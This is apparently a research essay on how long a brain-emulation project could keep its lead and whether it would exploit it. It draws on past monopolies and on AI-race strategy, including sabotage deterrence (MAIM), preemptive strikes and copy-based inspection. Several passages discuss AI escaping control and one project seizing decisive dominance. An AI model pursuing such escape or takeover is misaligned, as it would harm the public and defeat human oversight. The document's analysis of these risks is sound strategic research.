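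Musk's decisions affected the war in Ukraine. The Ukrainian army came to rely on Starlink soon after the invasion of February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on coverage near Crimea so that Ukrainian sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused because he feared that the attack would escalate the war. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this.

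Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk also ordered engineers in the same autumn to cut coverage in areas Ukraine was retaking, including part of the Kherson region, and that troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The refusal over Crimea is undisputed, and by itself it shows that the owner of a service can limit what its customers do with it, even in a war for their survival.

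In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made the service less dependent on Musk's goodwill. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that governments may hesitate to buy a service if they think the company could suspend it for political reasons. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) adds that foreign buyers may also see the company as too close to the American government. Either concern gives foreign governments a reason to pay for their own networks.

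### How long the alternatives took

Customers found a substitute quickly only when somebody else already had a suitable rocket:

| Service | Holder | Work on the alternative began | First success | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geostationary launches for Western Europe | United States | July 1973 | December 1979 | 6 years |
| Crews to the space station | Russia | 2010 | May 2020 | 10 years |
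| OneWeb's launches | Russia | March 2022 | October 2022, on an Indian rocket | 7 months |
| Large reusable rockets | SpaceX | 2016 or earlier, at Blue Origin | First orbit in January 2025, first landing that November | About 9 years |

The six years for Ariane exclude the decade of failed work on Europa, which had trained many of Ariane's engineers. The nine years for New Glenn also understate the time needed to build a competitor, because the rocket has flown only a few times and cannot yet replace the Falcon 9.

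European governments paid for Ariane, NASA paid for much of Dragon, and Bezos has put billions of dollars of his own money into Blue Origin. Ordinary customers did not pool their money to develop any of the new rockets or capsules. A satellite operator that needs one launch every few years would rather pay a high price, or wait, than spend a decade developing a rocket. In November, Halliwell (2026) was still asking in *I booked the first used Falcon 9 booster* where such operators would go when SpaceX retires the Falcon 9.

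The holders had more varied reasons for restraint. The United States wanted its allies to keep cooperating and could not easily refuse France what it gave Canada. Russia needed the money and a working station. SpaceX has contracts to fulfil. Unlike a state with a launch monopoly, it also needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch from the United States, and the agency has repeatedly held up Starship after failed tests.

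A state is less able to restrain a company whose services it depends on. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the money that SpaceX's Starlink held in the country because of a dispute with X, and X eventually obeyed the court's orders. Brazil could do this because it could manage without SpaceX's rockets. A year later the American government, which has far more power over SpaceX, found that it depended on those rockets.

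## How long would an emulation project keep its lead?

Past leads lasted anywhere from a few months to almost half a century:

| Milestone | Leader | Length of the lead | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First satellite | Soviet Union | Under 4 months | The United States was already building suitable rockets |
| First person in orbit | Soviet Union | 10 months | The United States was already building suitable rockets |
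| First two-stage thermonuclear explosion | United States | 3 years | Soviet physicists worked out the design |
| First atomic test | United States | 4 years | A Soviet crash programme, with help from spies |
| Reading Enigma regularly | Britain | 5 years | Germany's defeat |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ | Nearly 7 years | Academics found and published it |
| Crew flights to the space station | Russia | Nearly 9 years | NASA paid for an American capsule |
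| Landing the booster of an orbital rocket | SpaceX | About 10 years | Blue Origin landed one |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | 16 years | Academics found and published it |
| Reading Crypto AG's customers | CIA, at first with the BND | Up to 48 years | The firm lost its market and the CIA closed it |

The leads vary too much to give a typical figure for emulation, but the last column offers some guidance. Leads were shortest when a rival was already building nearly the same machine, and longest when the losing side did not know it was behind. In other cases, the length of the lead depended on whether anyone controlled a scarce input, how much a rival could steal, how much it would spend, and how many skilled people the work needed.

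### Proof that it works

A human emulation that could hold a conversation would show rivals that emulation works, as Hiroshima showed that the atomic bomb worked. In the 2008 exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson expected that news of even a very expensive emulation would draw enormous investment into the race. If every project had used a different method, the others would have to retool before they could copy the winner. Hanson couldn't think of many different methods, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

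The leader could keep quiet about its success, but its preparations would be hard to hide. The field's few hundred researchers are spread across separate academic labs, as Schons notes, and a serious project would have to hire many of them. Colleagues would notice if the new hires all stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

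### Scanning takes months at best

Scanning would probably be the slowest step for a rival to copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an informal 2026 post, estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes at current speeds would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. In expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue 16 to 24 times, so that synapses are visible under cheaper light microscopes. The best existing version would take about 900,000 microscope-years, but the post estimates that faster optics could cut this to 16,000.

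Sixteen thousand microscopes, at $175,000 to $250,000 each, would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and could scan one brain in a year. With 64,000, the scan would take three months. More equipment cannot shorten the process to less than several weeks, because the chemical preparation takes that long. The scan would also need 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers for a year. These estimates assume that the faster optics will work at the resolution needed to trace synapses, which nobody has yet shown.

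The post also estimates how fast a project could go if superhuman AI designed its experiments and traced its neurons. Working out how neurons change over time would take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a dish need 1 to 3 months to mature before experiments can begin. Testing the whole method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and the human scan 2 to 4 more. The post describes six months in total as very optimistic and more than a year as more likely.

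The same steps give a rough idea of how far behind a follower with equally good AI would be, depending on what it already had when the leader succeeded:

| What the follower already has | Steps left | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Neural models, mouse tests, human scan | 7 to 20 months |
| Good neural models | Mouse tests, human scan | 4 to 8 months |
| Good neural models and a tested scanning method | Human scan | 2 to 4 months |
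| A copy of the leader's emulation | None | The time it takes to move the file and find the chips |

Good neural models save a rival the most time. According to the post, people probably differ mainly in their wiring and much less in the rules by which their neurons change, so a rival that learned the leader's rules could use them for any brain.

Without such AI, everyone would be much slower. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing software's errors in each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take them 300 billion hours. A leader with much better software could therefore stay ahead for years, if it kept the software to itself.

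The fast schedule might require about $10 billion of equipment, not much more than NASA awarded for its two crew capsules. Many governments and several companies could afford that. James Miller expected governments to spend trillions once cheap emulations were clearly coming, which would make a rival as determined as Stalin quite likely.

Chips are the most obvious chokepoint. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But if China had a tenth of the world total that Dean projects for the end of 2027, it could run about 500 emulations, so a chip shortage would delay a rival's first emulation much less than it would delay a large population of them.

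### What a thief would need

Stealing a finished emulation would let a rival skip nearly all of this work, but the file would be very large. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would occupy 3 to 5 petabytes. Copying 4 petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 37 days. If compression reduced the file to 1 petabyte, the same connection would take about nine days, and a 100-gigabit connection would take less than a day.

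A project's security staff ought to notice a connection that runs at full speed for 37 days, but they might miss someone carrying the data out of the building. Data-centre drives that hold 122 terabytes are already on sale, and 33 of them could store all 4 petabytes.

The thief would then need about 20,000 H100-equivalents to run the emulation, so the thief would have to be a government or a large company. If the emulation was a copy of one of the leader's engineers, the thief would also gain someone who knew how the system worked. The engineer might refuse to help, but the thief could restart the copy from its saved state and try a different approach as often as it liked, which Soviet intelligence could not do with Klaus Fuchs.

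The methods would be easier to steal than the emulation. The equations for the neurons, the recipes for preparing tissue and the tracing software might total a few gigabytes, which a thief could copy in seconds over a fast connection. But the thief would still have to learn the laboratory work, which, as Schons points out, takes people years of practice.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) closely ties the risks of emulation to computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be fairly safe if owners could protect their computing time, and destabilising if others could easily steal it. A thief who could copy files and also take over other people's computers wouldn't need to own 20,000 chips.

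Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open research would be safer than secret research if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but could be more dangerous if they can't. They lean towards thinking that operators can, and tentatively recommend open methods and free software. If researchers took this advice, a sole project would be unlikely to keep a long lead, because its rivals would have the same methods.

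Recent evidence on computer security is less hopeful. Bogaart and colleagues report that an AI model that anyone can download broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders can use such models too, but an emulation project would have to patch its systems much faster than most organisations do now.

### Could the staff keep the secret?

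Hanson thought that the largest leads in history, such as humans' lead over other animals, lasted because the losing side could not copy what the winners had learned. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because other people could copy them. He expected knowledge to leak from emulation projects in the same way.

Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces keep them much longer when their people believe in the cause. He thought the Manhattan Project kept its secrets fairly well from Nazi Germany but leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism. Historians have identified only a few spies at Los Alamos, so "many" seems too strong. But a few were enough to leak the project's secrets, which is a bad sign for a project that needs thousands of employees.

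Emulated staff could make secrecy easier, since they can't take a job with a competitor or meet a foreign agent after work. The project could also sell their services over the internet while keeping the software on its own computers. Until it had emulations, however, it would depend on human scientists and laboratory workers.

Hanson replied that he had never claimed secrets were impossible to keep. He and Shulman were fairly close on how long a lead might last, since Shulman's "at least a few months" is compatible with Hanson's limit of about a year. They disagreed much more about what a project could do in that time.

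Some critics of emulation research expect leaks to start long before anyone emulates a whole brain. Researchers will first produce accurate models of single neurons, small circuits and perhaps the rules by which brains learn. AI companies would want these partial results and have the staff and computers to exploit them. A single project could try to do all the work in secret, but the critics doubt that such a large and long effort could avoid leaks.

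AI developers have taken few ideas from neuroscience in recent years, but the critics say this is because the field has not yet produced much worth taking. They may be right that developers would use a good model of human learning. If so, the leader's most valuable knowledge could spread while its first human emulation was still years away.

### The last missing ingredient

An emulation needs fast enough computers, a brain scan and good neural models. The length and value of a lead depend a good deal on which of these arrives last.

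*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures, drawing random values for the biological detail an emulation needs, the progress of computers, the project's budget and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived once computers, neural models and scanning were all ready. Computers came last in 56% of the futures, neural models in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of data on past computer performance, neural models came last in 51% and computers in 32%. Many of the other inputs were Sandberg's own guesses, so the percentages are weak evidence.

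Computing power now looks less likely to be the last requirement for emulation to be met. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that neither hardware nor algorithms are the main barrier to better brain models. If prices keep falling as Dean projects, chips would also become cheap enough some years before Schons expects the first human emulation.

| Last to arrive | Warning | Copies at the start | How a rival catches up |
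| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | Long, because emulations of smaller animals come first | One or a few | Waits for cheaper chips or spends more |
| Scanning | Some, because the equipment takes time to build | Possibly many copies of a few people | Builds its own microscopes and laboratories |
| Neural models | Perhaps very little | Possibly a great many | Discovers or steals the missing rules |

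If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, every project will have to wait for the same chips to get cheaper. Dean's figures imply that the price halves about every 2.3 years. A rival with half the leader's budget would then reach its first emulation 2.3 years later, and one with a tenth of the budget almost eight years later. This lead would be long but not worth much at first, because in Sandberg's model the computing for a single emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion in this case.

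If neural models are the last requirement to be met, the project's lead would depend on knowledge that a rival could steal or discover within months. But chips would already be cheap by then. In Sandberg's most typical result, a million dollars would run up to 1,000 emulations, and in some futures far more. A lead of a few months could therefore be worth more than an eight-year lead with one expensive copy. Sandberg also warns that the breakthrough could come after a long period in which most people thought the field had stalled.

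Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower then and its effects more gradual. They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them.

### A year for people, five for copies

A lead over rivals without emulations can also be worth more than its calendar length suggests, provided the copies can learn. At five times human speed, the estimated limit for early hardware, each copy would do five years of thinking during a 12-month lead. A lead as long as the atomic monopoly would give each copy about 20 years of thinking.

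A fast copy still has to wait for experiments. Suppose a task would take human researchers 12 months, with six months of thinking and six of waiting for neurons to grow or chips to arrive. Copies that think five times as fast would do the thinking in 1.2 months and then wait the same six, so they would finish in 7.2 months, only 1.7 times as fast as people. If waiting made up only a tenth of the task, they would finish 3.6 times as fast.

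The extra time would therefore help most with software, including the search for cheaper ways to run emulations, and least with scanning new people. Human managers would slow the copies down too. A copy that needed a manager's decision once a week would experience five weeks between decisions.

### A lead over emulators is not a lead over AI

The first emulation project would also have to compete with AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that AI will match human abilities before anyone emulates a person, and that the physical steps would then delay emulation by at least about another year. According to the post, a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, about a million times as much. If emulations became a hundred times more efficient, the memo would still cost about 10,000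 times as much.

AI could also shorten an emulation project's lead over its rivals. If AI does most of the design work, a rival with equally good AI can work just as fast. The gap between two projects would then depend partly on the gap between their AI systems, which in late 2026 is usually a matter of months.

One way to measure such gaps is to compare the best closed models, which only their developers can run freely, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the scores of the best open-weight models and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap for general ability, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance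 from just four months ago* reports the results of separate cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Comparison with the best closed models | Date | Gap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
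| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |

The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate them by almost a factor of two, so Kimi's three-month gap would be nearly six months. Raschka notes that the leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A secret emulation project would probably use its best private model, so the public figures are weak evidence of how far ahead it might be.

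The leading companies are even closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, with a Google model close behind. Chinese developers are only months behind, although China has received about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. The chip chokepoint has therefore not given American companies a long lead in public models.

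Emulation projects would probably keep their leads somewhat longer than AI developers do. An AI company can train its model on the answers a competitor's model gives to customers, but a rival that trained a model on an emulation's letters and reports would get only an imitation of the person. To make an emulation, it would still need a brain, a scan and good neural models. If the follower has plenty of money and good AI, a lead of six months to two years seems a reasonable guess, though theft could make it much shorter. Meanwhile, AI would keep improving. Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026, about two and a half months apart. At that pace, a project with an 18-month lead would face about seven new versions from that company alone before a second project succeeded.

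## What would make an emulation monopolist hold back or exploit its lead?

A project six months to two years ahead of everyone else could sell the work of its emulations, use them privately to improve emulation, or use them to disarm its rivals before they caught up. It could also combine these strategies. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that many software firms sell services while keeping their source code private, and an emulation project could rent out copies by the hour in the same way.

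### Profit or conquest

In posts he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson predicted that the project would sell emulations even if that made leaks more likely, because the revenue would be irresistible once an emulation cost much less than some profession's wages. Firms that seek profit also come to depend on their suppliers and customers. Hanson thought self-interest would discourage the newly rich from "capricious devastation", as it always had.

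Shulman thought a private owner would do better to wait, because the project could charge monopoly prices only while nobody else had the technology. An owner who expected emulations to overturn the economy would also care less about profits, which might be worthless afterwards. Shulman argued that a state that got ahead would probably disarm the others and kill people only where necessary to stop them from developing the same technology. The state might even have decent motives, such as wanting to disarm dictatorships.

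Hanson compared this argument to a "crazy paranoid rant". He argued that people can treat any new technology as a weapon in a total war, and that such a war exists as soon as a substantial group believes it does. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimate the advantage of coming first.

Yudkowsky replied that these beliefs matter only in some cases. They make no difference if progress is smooth, because nobody can get far enough ahead to dominate, or if one discovery gives its owner an advantage large enough to take over. Fear of a race can be self-fulfilling only between these extremes, where a leader pulls away if projects keep their work secret but not if they share it. Emulation could fit any of these cases, because a year's lead could improve efficiency by half or by a factor of thousands, depending on how productive the project's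 research is and how much hardware it has.

### When trade stops protecting people

Hanson's argument from self-interest assumes that the powerful gain more from trading with other people, or taxing them, than from robbing them. Shulman argued that this would stop being true once people's labour was worth less than their subsistence. Suppose a person needs $20 a day to live and an emulation can do the same day's work for $8. No employer would pay the person more than $8, so the person would need savings, charity or public support to live. The land and energy that kept the person alive might also be worth more to the owner of the emulations. Most selfish reasons for restraint would then be gone, though altruistic ones would remain.

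Yudkowsky doubted that emulations who were faster and far more numerous than their human owners would let themselves be exploited for long. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor masses killing the rich few. Shulman answered that most genocides of the past hundred years had targeted unusually prosperous minorities. "Most" is debatable, and many prosperous minorities have lived safely, so this is evidence that such violence is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

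The danger would probably come after the monopoly had ended. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, all the AI chips that Dean projects for the end of 2027 would run 500,000 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of 2.5 million people, compared with more than three billion workers worldwide. The project would still need people to grow food, build power stations and make chips, so trade would protect most people during a lead of a year or two. If the first emulation comes in the late 2040s, there may be far more chips, and the danger would then come sooner after the first emulation.

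### Which old restraints would hold?

The holders of past monopolies had at least seven reasons to hold back. An emulated workforce would weaken some of them much more than others:

| Restraint | Past example | With emulated workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce means | The United States had too few bombs | Holds while chips are scarce |
| Other people's labour and consent | Truman needed voters, Congress and officers | Much weaker |
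| Cost and visibility of use | An atomic attack would have cost allies and public support | Weaker for covert uses, unchanged for open war |
| Fear of retaliation | The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe | Mostly holds |
| Protection of a secret | Commanders let targets go to protect Ultra | Holds until rivals find out |
| Income from customers | Russia kept flying NASA's astronauts | Holds while selling pays better than private use |
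| Control of a firm by its state | SpaceX needs launch licences | Strong at first, then uncertain |

The need for other people weakens most, because loyal copies could replace soldiers and officials. But at first humans would still run the laboratories, power stations and chip factories, and they could stop work. Copies could improve software quickly but would still need factories to make chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so even a leading state might depend on an island it does not control.

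Emulations would also make some uses of power harder to see, and public revulsion cannot restrain uses that the public does not know about. The whole world would notice an atomic attack, but copies could write software for cyberattacks in secret, and the victims might not learn who was responsible.

A project that wanted to stay secret could not sell openly or threaten anyone, but it could still do private research, so it would tend to keep its copies to itself. Income from customers would give it a reason to sell the copies' work, but only while selling was the best use of the hardware. SpaceX already sells fewer launches because it has better uses for its rockets, and an emulation project would face the same choice for every hour of computing.

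### Fear of retaliation

A game-theory paper about AI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a formula for when a first strike against a nuclear state is worth the risk:

V* = (I + (1 − π) · D) / π

V* is the smallest prize that would justify the attack, π is the chance of destroying the other side's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage its retaliation would do, and I is the cost of making the attempt. The table uses invented numbers, with I set at 2:

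| Attacker | π | D | Prize needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state with an even chance of success | 0.5 | 100 | 104 |
| A state whose copies have found most of the rival's weapons | 0.9 | 100 | 13 |
| A state that counts most of its losses as replaceable copies | 0.5 | 10 | 14 |

An emulated workforce could therefore make war more attractive by finding the enemy's weapons or by making losses easier to bear. Shulman makes the second point when he argues that superorganisms might accept a war that killed 90% of them. But the human rulers of such a state would not be replaceable, and the copies would depend on power stations and data centres that an enemy could destroy.

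Finding the weapons would be hard too. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on whether AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive abilities. A few thousand emulated engineers would be much less capable than a superintelligence, so fear of retaliation should still restrain a project with a short lead.

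*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this restraint would disappear in a race to AI, because the winner would be too dominant for the loser to strike back. But that assumes the winner has a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not get the governments it wanted. Loyal copies might be better at governing an occupied country than foreign soldiers were, but the project would first need enough hardware to run them.

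### Would a state let a firm keep it?

Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it in private hands. A firm that released cheap emulations could push wages below subsistence and upset the military balance. Shulman thought governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to knowingly allow such a release.

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended something similar for AI, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Two years later, private companies still lead the field. A government might also take time to recognise an emulation firm's importance, especially if the first copy ran slowly and cost more than any employee.

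A state's power over the firm may not last. Early on, the state could cut off the firm's electricity or seize its chips. Later, the firm might have loyal copies running in several countries and a government that relied on their work, as the American government relies on SpaceX.

Nationalisation would not generally make restraint more likely. In some countries it would put the technology under an elected government, but that government would also have an army and military secrets. Income from customers would matter less to a state than to a firm. Every other government would also see from the seizure that the state thought emulation could decide who dominated the world.

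### The closing window

A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it soon. Von Neumann and Russell made this argument about the atomic bomb, and it would apply more strongly to a lead of 18 months than to one expected to last 20 years. An emulation project would probably do best to wait a while before acting, because its copies would need time to work. Its advantage might grow for months and then shrink as a rival got closer to its own first emulation.

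Rivals, meanwhile, would want to strike before the leader could disarm them. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. A leader that expected an attack would have a further reason to disarm its rivals first, and rivals that foresaw this would have more reason to attack.

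Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the other side's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a state that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

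Emulation would probably cause less alarm at first, because one emulation that cost thousands of dollars an hour to run would not look like a threat to a nuclear state. The most dangerous time would come when running an emulation cost less than human wages and the leader suddenly stopped selling the copies' work, because its rivals would have to guess what the copies were doing instead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

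In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter any attempt to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried state would start by spying on its rival's project. It might then secretly sabotage the training of an AI model, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power, and finally bomb the data centre.

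Hendrycks and colleagues think states would behave like this anyway, as the United States did when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They propose ways to make such a standoff safer. States would explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

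Critics quickly raised problems:

- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Oscar Delaney, doubts that sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation does.
- David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the threat might not cost a determined rival enough. AI might also improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react.
- Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks states cannot see their rivals' progress well enough to know when to act.
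- *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects learned to resist cyberattacks, only missiles would be left, which would be "dangerously unstable". Two of its authors also wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall.

The most serious objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or refuses and a rival destroys it, so it may as well try to keep it.

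Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful. A state that kept going would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. They expect self-improving AI to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. These points show how sabotage could slow a project, but they don't fully answer Rehman, because a project that expected to survive it would still have good reason to continue.

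Other writers want to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for whatever AI brings, including new enemy weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could withstand a rival's first emulations would have less reason to bomb them.

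### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prospect of a decisive military advantage, the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, is also a reason not to race. Rivals who expect the winner to gain that advantage have a reason to attack before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give the few people who commanded it enough power to end democracy at home.

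The dangers of war and of harm to democracy both apply to emulation. Loss of control seems less likely because an emulation has human motives and abilities, and its owner can test it and restore it from a saved state. A government would therefore see racing as less self-destructive, which would make restraint harder to negotiate.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other did. They illustrate it with these scores:

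| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman seem to have swapped the 2 and the 0 in their printed table, since as printed, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did. With those corrected, holding back is the better choice when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rival holds back, so p must be above about 0.11. They conclude that inspection could make an agreement work even if it were far from perfect.

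But the result depends on the score of 0 for being left behind, only one point below the score for a race. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst outcomes. If that outcome scores −100, p must be above 0.93, and inspection would have to be very good.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that growing shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so they want the United States to avoid provoking it. The same advice could apply to emulation, where no large national race has started yet.

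### Are laboratories and data centres easier targets than atomic plants?

In the late 1940s the US Air Force could not locate many of its Soviet targets. Large data centres are much easier to find, because satellites can detect their construction and their heat. Hendrycks and colleagues write that no existing defence can protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

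Destroying a workforce of emulations would still be difficult, because different emulations could run in ordinary commercial data centres in different cities, and backups would fit on a few dozen drives. The chips that run any one emulation must be close together, because at five times human speed they have only about 9 microseconds in each step to exchange results, and a signal in optical fibre travels less than two kilometres in that time. To stop the whole workforce, a rival might have to destroy much of a country's computing, which would be a major war rather than a limited strike.

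The scanning laboratory would be a better target. It might need 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand workers, though the project could spread them over many ordinary buildings. Saboteurs could damage the preserved brain or corrupt the images, which might delay the project by months. An attack on the laboratory would achieve little once the scan was finished and copied, so a rival would have to attack before anyone knew whether the emulation would work.

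In 1948 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to retaliate with if its plants were attacked. The United States or China could retaliate with nuclear weapons for an attack on an emulation project in its territory. The project's buildings would be easier to hit than the Soviet plants were, but attacking them would be much more dangerous.

### Could an offer to share control succeed?

An offer to share emulation would run into the commitment problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. A rival would also worry about the inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Stalin, for example, worried that foreigners might report where his atomic plants were.

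Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet in use throughout the economy and the army. Emulation would best meet these conditions before the first brain is successfully emulated. A project with thousands of microscopes trained on one human brain would be fairly distinctive, and nobody would yet depend on emulated workers. After a few years of sales, the same data centre might run both emulated accountants and emulated weapons designers, which would make civilian and military uses harder to tell apart.

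The best time for an agreement would therefore be before either side had a monopoly. Each would then have less to lose if the other cheated, and neither would have to give up an advantage first. A leader with a working emulation would find it harder to reach an agreement, especially if its rival expected to catch up within a year and could wait instead.

### Inspectors who forget

Shulman proposed in 2010 that copies could carry out the inspections. If two states that distrusted each other both had governments staffed by loyal copies, they would put copies from both sides in a joint team, inside open-source software that protected it from tampering. All the team's members would see the same information from cameras and other sensors. They could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them, and each member would have its own way to warn the world of a violation.

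The states would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, erasing what they had learned so that neither side could use it to plan an attack. A human inspector who had seen Stalin's reactors could not have been made to forget them.

This proposal mainly addresses the fear that inspection will help an enemy. It could also make a step-by-step agreement safer, since each side could check one step before taking the next, but it would not make anyone keep a promise. An alarm would be useful only if the other side could still respond, and a leader with a decisive advantage could ignore it. The inspectors would also miss any site they did not know about. Shulman's solution was to let teams observe and test every citizen, which would be a very intrusive condition for a treaty.

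The method also requires both sides to trust the hardware, the loyalty of their own copies and the reset itself, because one hidden recording would defeat the reset's purpose. Above all, both sides would need emulations. A sole project would own every inspector unless it scanned people from the rival state and ran them on machines the rival could check, which would give away much of the technology before the treaty had begun to work.

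Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which might report only whether a site had broken the rules. These inspectors would not need a second emulation project and could be ready long before the first one succeeded. Both governments would still have to agree on an AI system that neither could secretly control.
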